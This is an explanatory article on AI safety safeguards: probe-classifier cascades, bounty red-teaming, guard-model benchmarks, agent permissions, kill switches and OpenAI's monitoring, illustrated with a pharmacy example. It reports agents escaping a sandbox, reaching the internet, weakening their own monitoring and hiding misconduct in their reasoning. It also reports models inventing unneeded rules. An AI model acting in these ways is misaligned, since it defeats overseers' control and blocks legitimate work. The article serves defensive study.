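If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which converts to a probability of 20%. Without averaging, the one token would have given a probability above 99.9%. Sixteen tokens that each score 2 average 2, or 88%. When the probe is in use, the team replaces the sliding window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software needs to store only one number.

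Training labels also apply to whole exchanges rather than individual tokens. Two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^mₜ, where mₜ is the average score at that token. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the opening paragraph as harmless, but is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply. This suits deployment, where one false alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

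The probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers did, so combining them caught more attacks than either alone.

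In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5%. Those go to the Haiku-based classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, the final score is 0.75, or a probability of about 68%, and the threshold determines whether the system blocks the reply. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

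### How well the successor held up

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme in which people attacked each design. Participants looked for a single method that would get eight forbidden questions answered, for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. An automated grader compared the answers with those of an unguarded model, and the team counted an attack as high-risk if more than five of the eight answers had at least half as much detail as the unguarded model's.

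| Design | High-risk attacks found | Per thousand queries | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

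Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The savings are substantial, but the ranking by robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about four high-risk attacks. Finding just one was encouraging, but a second would have doubled the rate and put it above the cascade's. The comparison wasn't fully controlled either, since the designs guarded different Claude models and the team changed the reward scheme and half the questions partway through. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. They think people still need to attack the filters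 regularly, because automated tests alone can lead a team to tune its filters to a limited set of examples.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a filter normally scores live traffic without acting on it. On its web page, Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the team measured the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic also describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, which refused 0.073%. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead presents the two-stage cascade as the production system and gives 0.036%, so people who quote the two figures may mean different designs.

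The pharmacy chain shouldn't expect such a low rate from a filter for doses. Few Claude users write about chemical weapons, but most of the chain's customers write about medicines, and many of their harmless messages will resemble harmful ones.

### Filters that a deployer can obtain

Most deployers will use a filter that someone else built. They can download guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, assemble checks with a toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails, or pay a cloud company for a hosted service. Suppliers publish test results, but independent test results are more useful.

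*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Results for five of them show how much the models differed.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
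| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% |

Llama Guard rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed nearly four out of five harmful ones. Larger models were not always better, since the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outperformed the 9-billion-parameter version overall.

Young created 145 new prompts for the study. Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the publicly available prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. He suspects that some of the public prompts were in the models' training data, but acknowledges that he can't prove it and that the new prompts may be harder.

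All the models scored lower on the new prompts, but for some of them the drop is misleading. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that passed everything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's totals allow a fairer comparison using harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and at most 36% of the new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell 26 points in Young's comparison, but it missed most harmful prompts in both sets, catching roughly a fifth to a quarter of them.

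The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template Young used to phrase the task, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within about one point. Two of the tested models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict, in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. A deployer's software should therefore accept only a clear "safe" or "unsafe" from a guard model and treat anything else as a filter failure.

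Young's study is a single-author preprint, and he ran each prompt only once. He also left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing, so the pharmacy chain can't use his results to judge whether its current supplier or Microsoft's hosted filters would do better.

They also don't cover languages other than English. Young cites earlier studies in which guard models did consistently worse on other languages. One response is to translate training examples, as Anthropic does, but a deployer who buys a filter can't easily tell how thoroughly the supplier did this. If many of the chain's customers write in Polish or Urdu, the chain should have pharmacists who speak those languages write test messages, including harmless ones.

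Filters can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input even in English. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guard models on records of agents' actions in formats they hadn't been trained on, and on policies they hadn't met before. AgentDoG, a guard made for agents, did best on the agents' records but less well on the unfamiliar policies. PolicyGuard, made for checking policies, did well on one of the policy tests and failed on the agents' records. The paper's own model was steadier than both. On average it beat a Qwen3Guard model of the same size by 45 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The developers ran the comparison, so that margin deserves some caution, but the specialised guards' failures are still a good reason to test a filter on the input it will receive.

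A deployer that can't retrain a filter it bought could add a second model to predict when the filter is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on 13 datasets that the second model hadn't been trained on. The three most consistent methods gave a language model examples of the filter's right and wrong verdicts. Their predictions of whether the filter was right were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting it. Two of the three methods helped on 11 of the 13 datasets. The benefit was generally smaller for filters that were already accurate, so the deployer should try a better filter first.

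### Giving each check its own job

A deployer with several filters also has to decide what each one is for and what happens after it returns a result. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) studies this question with Qwen3-4B, a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The paper uses existing kinds of check and divides the work into four decisions. Admission determines whether a request may enter the system. Routing determines how to handle it, for example with special instructions if the user may be at risk of self-harm. The evidence decision determines whether the system has found source material good enough to support an answer, and release determines whether the user gets the finished reply.

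When the daughter asks about three tablets, the admission step should accept her question and the routing step should send her to the pharmacist on duty. For a more ordinary question, such as whether to take a tablet with food, the evidence step would look up the medicine's leaflet, and the release step would compare the assistant's reply with it.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the connections between these decisions matter by cutting them while leaving the checks in place. In one experiment, the system still recorded every rejection at admission but let the requests through. The share of harmful requests it intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. In another, the release check no longer received the source passages. The share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mainly because the check blocked far more answers (34.0% instead of 5.5%). The answers that got through were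 about as faithful to their sources as before. So at the pharmacy, a sudden rise in blocked replies might mean that the leaflets aren't reaching the output filter, even if the assistant is answering well.

The team also removed whole stages and sent the system 400 harmful prompts. With every stage in place, 0.25% of the prompts produced an unsafe answer, and removing only the output check didn't change that rate. Removing only the input check raised it to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%. The output check therefore stopped attacks when the input check was missing, so the unchanged rate alone isn't a good reason to drop it to save money. The prompts mostly tested the input side, and the experiment didn't measure how well the output check catches unsupported answers, which it also looks for.

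In a test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and passed 89.5% of the harmless ones. The unguarded model blocked 69.0% and passed 98.5%. A system built with NeMo Guardrails blocked 52.0% and passed all the harmless prompts, though Zhou and colleagues configured it themselves and another set-up might do better. SAFESHIELD had the highest overall accuracy, but only because half the prompts were harmful. If the same rates held for the pharmacy's 10,000 weekly messages, of which 100 are harmful, SAFESHIELD would catch 19 more harmful messages than the unguarded model and block about 890 more harmless ones. The chain would have to decide whether catching those 19 justifies blocking the other 890, and the answer would be different for sedatives and for hay fever tablets.

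On the team's broader set of 600 scenarios, SAFESHIELD handled 498 correctly, or 83%. It did best on questions likely to produce made-up answers (97%) and worst on judging whether a reply was acceptable (70%), where the problem often concerned values rather than plainly harmful content. In a small check across five languages, it blocked all 15 harmful prompts, but three prompts per language are too few to show much, and the check didn't measure how often the system blocks harmless messages in those languages.

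All of these tests used one main model. The design also treats each message separately, so it would need changes for a long conversation. When SAFESHIELD finds no source passage that is good enough, it lets the model answer without one. The pharmacy chain should change this rule for questions about doses, so that the assistant hands the customer over to a pharmacist.

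## Limiting and watching what agents do

A text filter checks what a model writes, but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose the pharmacy chain also has its assistant work each night through the refill requests that the branches didn't get to. One night it finds records for two different men named Jan Kowalski, merges them as duplicates, approves a refill from the merged record and sends the text "Your refill is ready to collect." Pharmacy staff merge records, approve refills and text customers every day, so no single step looks wrong, and a filter would find nothing in the message to flag.

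The steps also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Staff can separate the records in the morning if the system kept the originals, and they can cancel the refill until Mr Kowalski collects it. Once he has swallowed the tablets, nobody can undo the mistake, so the strictest check should come just before he collects them.

Longer tasks make both problems worse, because an agent takes many more steps before a person looks at its work. In July, when OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model, the company's Dean W. Ball warned that longer tasks bring new risks, as thezvi records in *openai shares some alignment problems*.

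### Limits that apply before an action runs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The night agent has to read records and request refills but not merge records, so the chain can leave that permission out of its account. The agent then can't merge the two Kowalskis' records by mistake, whatever the model outputs. This is the most dependable kind of prevention, since nobody has to detect anything, but staff must merge the real duplicates themselves. Permissions also don't ensure that an agent uses its access correctly, so one that is allowed to approve refills can still approve the wrong ones.

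The chain could use a sandbox by giving the agent a copy of the records each night and having ordinary software transfer its changes to the real records after a check. Mistakes in the copy harm nobody. But a refill eventually has to reach the real dispensing system, so a sandbox is better suited to preparing refills than to submitting them.

A sandbox also prevents harm only as long as agents can't escape it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. The company now puts several barriers around frontier training, including virtual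 machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) and limits at the edge of the network.

Limits on spending and speed cap the total damage from a fault, though they don't prevent the first mistake. If a pharmacy chain's agent can approve at most 40 refills an hour and a fault makes every approval wrong, a pharmacist who notices after three hours has up to 120 refills to trace. Without the limit, the agent might have approved the whole backlog of 900. The cap has to apply to all the chain's agents together, because ten agents with an allowance of 40 each can approve 400 an hour.

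An action reviewer is a second model that reads each proposed action and the steps that led to it, then allows or blocks the action. For example, it could detect that a refill came from a record merged four minutes earlier. OpenAI requires a reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes what Auto-Review should block but gives no error rates.

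Anyone buying such a reviewer should ask for those rates, because errors add up over a task. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful block in a task of 50 actions is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. If only five of the 50 actions change anything and the chain sends only those to the reviewer, the chance falls to about 5%. Missed actions are harder to deal with. A reviewer that catches 90% of harmful actions still lets one in ten run, and an agent that tries again after a block gets another chance. The software should therefore count the blocks and hand the task to a person after two or three.

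Human approval can prevent harm that software would miss, if the person has time to look. At 30 seconds each, 900 refills would take a pharmacist seven and a half hours, so the chain might require approval only for sedatives, strong painkillers and any refill from a record that changed that night. The approval screen should show the request itself and the recent changes to the record. The agent's summary isn't enough, because if the agent had mistaken two men for one, its summary would repeat the mistake.

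### Watching an agent and stopping it

A monitor that reads a log afterwards can't prevent the actions recorded in it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's earlier system for coding agents reviewed each session after it had ended. The delay matters little when a session lasts five minutes, but an agent that works for hours may finish before anyone knows there is a problem.

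But when harm takes several steps, a fast monitor can catch an early step in time for staff to prevent the later ones. If an alert about the merged records arrives at 2 a.m. and someone cancels the refill before the branch opens at 8 a.m., Mr Kowalski never gets the wrong tablets. If the alert arrives at noon, staff can only limit how long he takes them.

Shutdown also limits harm that has already begun, but only if the stop command reaches everything it should. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a system, announced on 9 November, for stopping any job that uses a model on the company's research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each new job requests an identification number, which it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor or a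 researcher has ended the job, the engine refuses its requests.

Output stops within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the engines cache recent permissions instead of sending every query to the central service. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this fail-closed rule already applied to frontier research at launch and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

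CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other software may keep running after the model is stopped. At the pharmacy, refills already in the dispensing queue would still go out, so the chain's stop command must also freeze the queue. Failing closed is easier to accept for the night agent than for the assistant that answers questions about doses, because most customers can wait a few hours for a refill.

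CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has ended jobs and how often false alerts have led to an intervention.

### OpenAI's monitoring system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a system for detecting agents that deceive, act without authorisation or manipulate their evaluations. The system is a cascade, like Anthropic's newer filters. The news outlets NDTV Profit and Diario TI give the fullest accounts of its stages.

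The first stage uses probes. OpenAI has tuned them for high recall, and they raise many false alarms as a result. The company is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next stage.

A random sample makes it possible to estimate what the probes miss. Suppose the probes read 10,000 agent sessions and flag 1,000, of which 60 turn out to be real problems. The sample contains 450 of the other 9,000 sessions. If the later stages find two real problems in those 450, the best estimate for all 9,000 is 40, and the probes' recall is about 60 out of 100. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, and the true number could plausibly be below 10 or above 100. It also leaves out any problem the later stages fail to recognise. Even so, it is an improvement on March, when OpenAI said it could not yet confidently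 measure how much its earlier monitor missed in open-ended real use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

Next, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

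OpenAI found that, as a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than the other two GPT-5.6 models, though it acknowledges writing the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the full transcript lets the investigator understand a sequence of actions, which the case of the two Kowalskis requires. OpenAI uses separate investigators for incidents that need intervention and for behaviour that merits research.

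For sensitive work, the system then compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. An agent's own account may be incomplete or wrong, but a network log shows which outside computers its machine contacted. The pharmacy chain could similarly compare the agent's log with the dispensing system's list of refills.

Finally, the system can page staff. Where paging is on, the most serious alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

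OpenAI keeps these alerts out of the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. If a model were rewarded less whenever its written reasoning revealed misconduct, it might learn to hide the misconduct and carry on, which OpenAI says it has observed. When a training example triggers the monitor, the company keeps the example and leaves the reward unchanged, so the model may go on being rewarded for something it shouldn't do. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI uses other controls in training to try to discourage deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The company also uses monitoring as a measurement, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

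### What the system covers

Diario TI gives the most detail about which work OpenAI monitors and when an alert can page someone.

| Use | What OpenAI monitors | Paging of OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Every reinforcement learning run with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | At any hour |
| Evaluations and other tool use in research | Everything with models at that level, and most work with models rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Working hours |
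| Internal Codex | All traffic | Switched off |
| Customers' use | Tool use with models above the critical cybersecurity threshold, with some gaps | No routine review by OpenAI staff |

OpenAI limits paging because of false alarms. An alert about internal Codex can go unread even if the system produces it quickly, so "monitored" means much less there than in frontier training. OpenAI is working on a rule that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

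The system's coverage of customers has other gaps. It checks tool use through the Responses API, an interface for developers, but not through another, Chat Completions. It also follows agreements not to retain a customer's data, which can leave it with less context. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user why. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A deployer like the pharmacy chain should ask whether its connection to the model is covered, and name someone to receive the alerts.

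The performance figures come from OpenAI, including those from a replay of the July incident, in which the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay and that OpenAI gives no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, tested an earlier version. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July, but they didn't assess the later changes. METR is now due to examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

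A live case in September is more informative than the replay. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person opened the case three minutes later, within the 30-minute target for alerts that OpenAI had set in August.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, after confusion about whether to stop it. Detection took less than a tenth of the time between the breach and the end of the run. Control Room could have cut off the model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gave the order. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety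 monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under the rules OpenAI published in November, work in training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### From training to public use

Those rules appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November post that describes four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring. OpenAI relies on each layer to a different degree as a model moves from training to staff use and then to public use.

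Sandboxing matters most during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, so the company can't count on its behaviour. A model can also do much of its training offline, so strict isolation has relatively few drawbacks at this stage.

A model is harder to isolate once staff use it. They may connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, because it would be of little use to them otherwise. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring, and looks in particular for data leaving the company and attempts to bypass security limits.

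Once the model is in public use, OpenAI also has to deal with deliberate misuse, and it no longer controls everything the model is connected to. The pharmacy chain, for example, decides what its night agent may do in the dispensing system. OpenAI's staff also don't routinely review the cases that its external monitor flags. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's training and on automatic blocking, and the deployer has to do much of the work of limiting permissions.

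The chain can introduce its agent in similar stages. It could first give the agent a copy of the records and no connection to the dispensing system, then let it propose refills for pharmacists to approve, and only later let it approve routine refills on its own. Each step removes a barrier, so the chain should have a replacement for that barrier working first.

### Monitoring that an agent cannot change

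In October, OpenAI disclosed that coding agents had weakened its monitoring during ordinary engineering work. The company says it can't yet explain why, but the organisational remedy is the same whatever the cause.

Part of the remedy is to apply least privilege to the monitor: an agent's account should not have permission to change the monitor's settings or alerts. If a task seems to require such a change, the agent can propose it, and a person responsible for the monitoring can decide. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also specifically instructed Auto-Review to block attempts to disable monitoring. This is a useful second check, but it is less dependable than withholding the permission.

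Monitoring must also cover whatever an agent launches. OpenAI saw several cases where it was monitoring an agent but not a new deployment the agent had started. If monitoring depends on a setting in code the agent writes, the agent in effect decides whether to include it. The platform should attach a monitor whenever a new job starts and refuse to run any job without one. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically end any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

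Control Room enforces its stop orders on the same principle. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research teams write and constantly change the code of individual jobs, while nearly all jobs get their model output through a few shared routes. The company also searches continually for models started outside the system.

If the pharmacy's night agent starts a second program to send the text messages, that program should automatically get the same monitor, and any refills it requests should count towards the same limit of 40 an hour. The dispensing system can enforce this by rejecting requests from any program whose activity isn't reaching the monitor. If the monitor broke, the night's refills would then wait until morning, when a pharmacist could process them by hand.

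## Setting thresholds and staffing the response

The night agent's refills can wait until morning, but a pharmacist needs to read an alarm about a possible overdose that night. The filter's threshold determines how many such alarms there are and who is affected by its errors. If the chain lowers the threshold, more customers with harmless questions have to wait and pharmacists spend more time on false alarms, but if it raises the threshold, more dangerous messages get through and patients may be harmed.

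### One million exchanges a day

Suppose the assistant grows into a national service with one million exchanges a day, ten of which could lead to somebody's death. The chain adds a filter for only those cases. The filter has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flagged.

The filter catches 9 of the 10 dangerous exchanges and also flags about 500 harmless ones, so about 1.8% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, pharmacists spend about 42 hours a day reviewing them.

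Few alarms are real because harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. Perfect recall would raise the real share only to 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.5% and save 21 hours a day. The chain should therefore ask its supplier for a precise false positive rate, measured on a large sample. A test on 1,000 harmless messages can't distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, which would double the false alarms, because at either rate the test would usually produce at most one.

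A second stage reduces the work considerably. Suppose a slower, more accurate model rereads the 509 flagged exchanges, keeps 95% of the dangerous ones and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones. The pharmacists then spend less than three hours a day reading about 34 alarms, a quarter of them real. Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, or roughly one more missed case every two days. The chain should test the second model on messages the first filter has flagged, because the harmless ones among them are the hardest to tell from dangerous ones, and a test on ordinary traffic would overstate the model's accuracy.

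Another way to reduce the work is to review accounts instead of single messages. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. A short added instruction asks whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. (The recall figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so harm that both overlooked doesn't count against them.)

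At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million exchanges a day would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take more than 800 hours to read. But according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night, and its security team gets the accounts with several serious flags in a day. If the million exchanges came from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, and false alarms were independent, about 9,100 accounts would have at least one false alarm but only about 50 would have three or more. In practice, false alarms cluster, since a toxicology student, for example, may set off the filter many times in one afternoon.

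凤凰网 also reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background. The pharmacy could use a nightly review like this to find people who collect sedatives from several branches, but it would come too late to help with an overdose.

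### A rule for choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous one and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message through costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. The chain should flag the message when the first amount is larger, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the chain should flag any message with a probability of danger above 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%. That threshold is very low, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a death justifies five minutes of a pharmacist's time.

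The rule requires a true probability, and a filter's score often isn't one. Suppose engineers trained the filter on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, and a message scores 0.99. In the training data, that score means odds of 99 to 1 that the message is dangerous. In live traffic, where the odds before reading the message are 10 to 999,990, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. The message is still worth reviewing under the rule above, but its score doesn't mean it is almost certainly dangerous.

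If the chain can't convert scores into probabilities, it can compare two thresholds directly. In the earlier example with 10,000 weekly messages, a lower threshold caught six more harmful messages and flagged 396 more harmless ones. That is 66 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so the lower threshold is worth it if a miss is more than 66 times as bad as a false alarm.

It is hard to decide what to include in F and M. A false alarm costs the chain some wages, but it also takes up a customer's time, and she may give up and guess. After a miss, the patient may die and the chain may have to pay a settlement. A chain that counted only its own expenses would usually set the wrong threshold, and it wouldn't be obvious from the formula whether that threshold was too high or too low.

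F also depends on what happens after a flag. The chain can add a pharmacist's phone number to a reply at a low score because doing so causes almost no harm, but withholding the reply causes more and should require a higher score. Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms on Fable 5 partly because most flagged users still get an answer from an Opus model.

Staffing also limits the choice of threshold. If the chain pays for only 20 hours of review a day, its pharmacists can read 240 of the 509 alarms. If they chose which alarms to read at random, they would find about four of the nine real cases. A higher threshold that produced 240 alarms and caught seven dangerous messages would be better, even though the monitor's own recall would be 70% instead of 90%.

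### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". It sets the classifier's boundary some distance from the dangerous requests, so if the classifier makes a small error or a user finds a minor bypass, what gets through is probably still harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

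The pharmacy could do the same with paracetamol. If the most an adult should take in a day is 4,000 mg, the output filter could send every reply that mentions more than 3,000 mg to a pharmacist. A filter that misread a total by 500 mg would still stop a reply recommending 4,200 mg. But patients whose doctors had told them to take the full 4,000 mg would have to wait while a pharmacist checked a correct answer.

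Anthropic's main example of the margin working is the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only borderline material. The tests are reasonable evidence for this, although Anthropic was judging its own safeguard. Although it considered the gap minor, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and programmers with harmless requests got more false alarms as a result.

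A margin gives little protection against a universal bypass, because an attacker can use the bypass to get the dangerous requests through directly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards such a bypass in a brief initial test.

Users near the boundary complained from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complaining that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. It also lists a bug report about help with a security architect's CV. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute,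 which trains security staff, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on responding to security incidents. These individual reports from the first days don't give an error rate, but they are what one would expect from a filter that blocked almost all biology. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

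Some of the usefulness lost to safeguards can be measured. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Users can also be charged for false alarms. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers stop before any output, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifier stops at that point. It says the first three have the lowest false positive rates. That makes the policy fairer on average, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked before any output is still charged.

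The August update to the biology safeguards also allowed more clinical work by healthcare professionals, but not virology, toxicology or molecular design. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by roughly a further 60% and biology blocks by roughly 40%. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those on 5.1. But the August post gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the large margin provided, or how much of that protection Anthropic gave up by shrinking the margin.

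Some complaints about caution have nothing to do with a classifier's threshold, so loosening it wouldn't help. For example, Anthropic found that both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 tend to invent extra rules during long tasks. Infobae reports that Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review those rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

### When two layers miss the same message

Suppose the chain has an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 10% of dangerous exchanges. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of those exchanges. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a guide for engineers, recommends layers because it treats them as independent checks that must all fail before harm gets through. But filters that run separately can still miss the same exchanges.

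Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures has a cause that defeats both layers at once, while the rest occur independently. If each layer misses a share q, the share that both miss is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 10% and β at one fifth, this gives 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. With ten dangerous exchanges a day, one would get past both filters about every four days instead of every ten days.

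Most of the 2.6% comes from the shared failures, which limits how much an extra layer can help. A third filter with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 2.05%, while halving only the shared failures would reduce it to about 1.6%. The chain would therefore do better to find out what its two filters have in common than to buy a third one like them.

The most likely shared cause of failure is a common base model. If the supplier built both filters from the same small language model, both may misclassify the same Polish slang for an overdose. Filters from different suppliers can share training data, especially public examples. They can also apply the same written policy that omits a danger, or both receive only the latest message when the important detail came earlier. Deliberate attacks make joint failure more likely, because an attacker keeps looking for a message that passes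 both filters.

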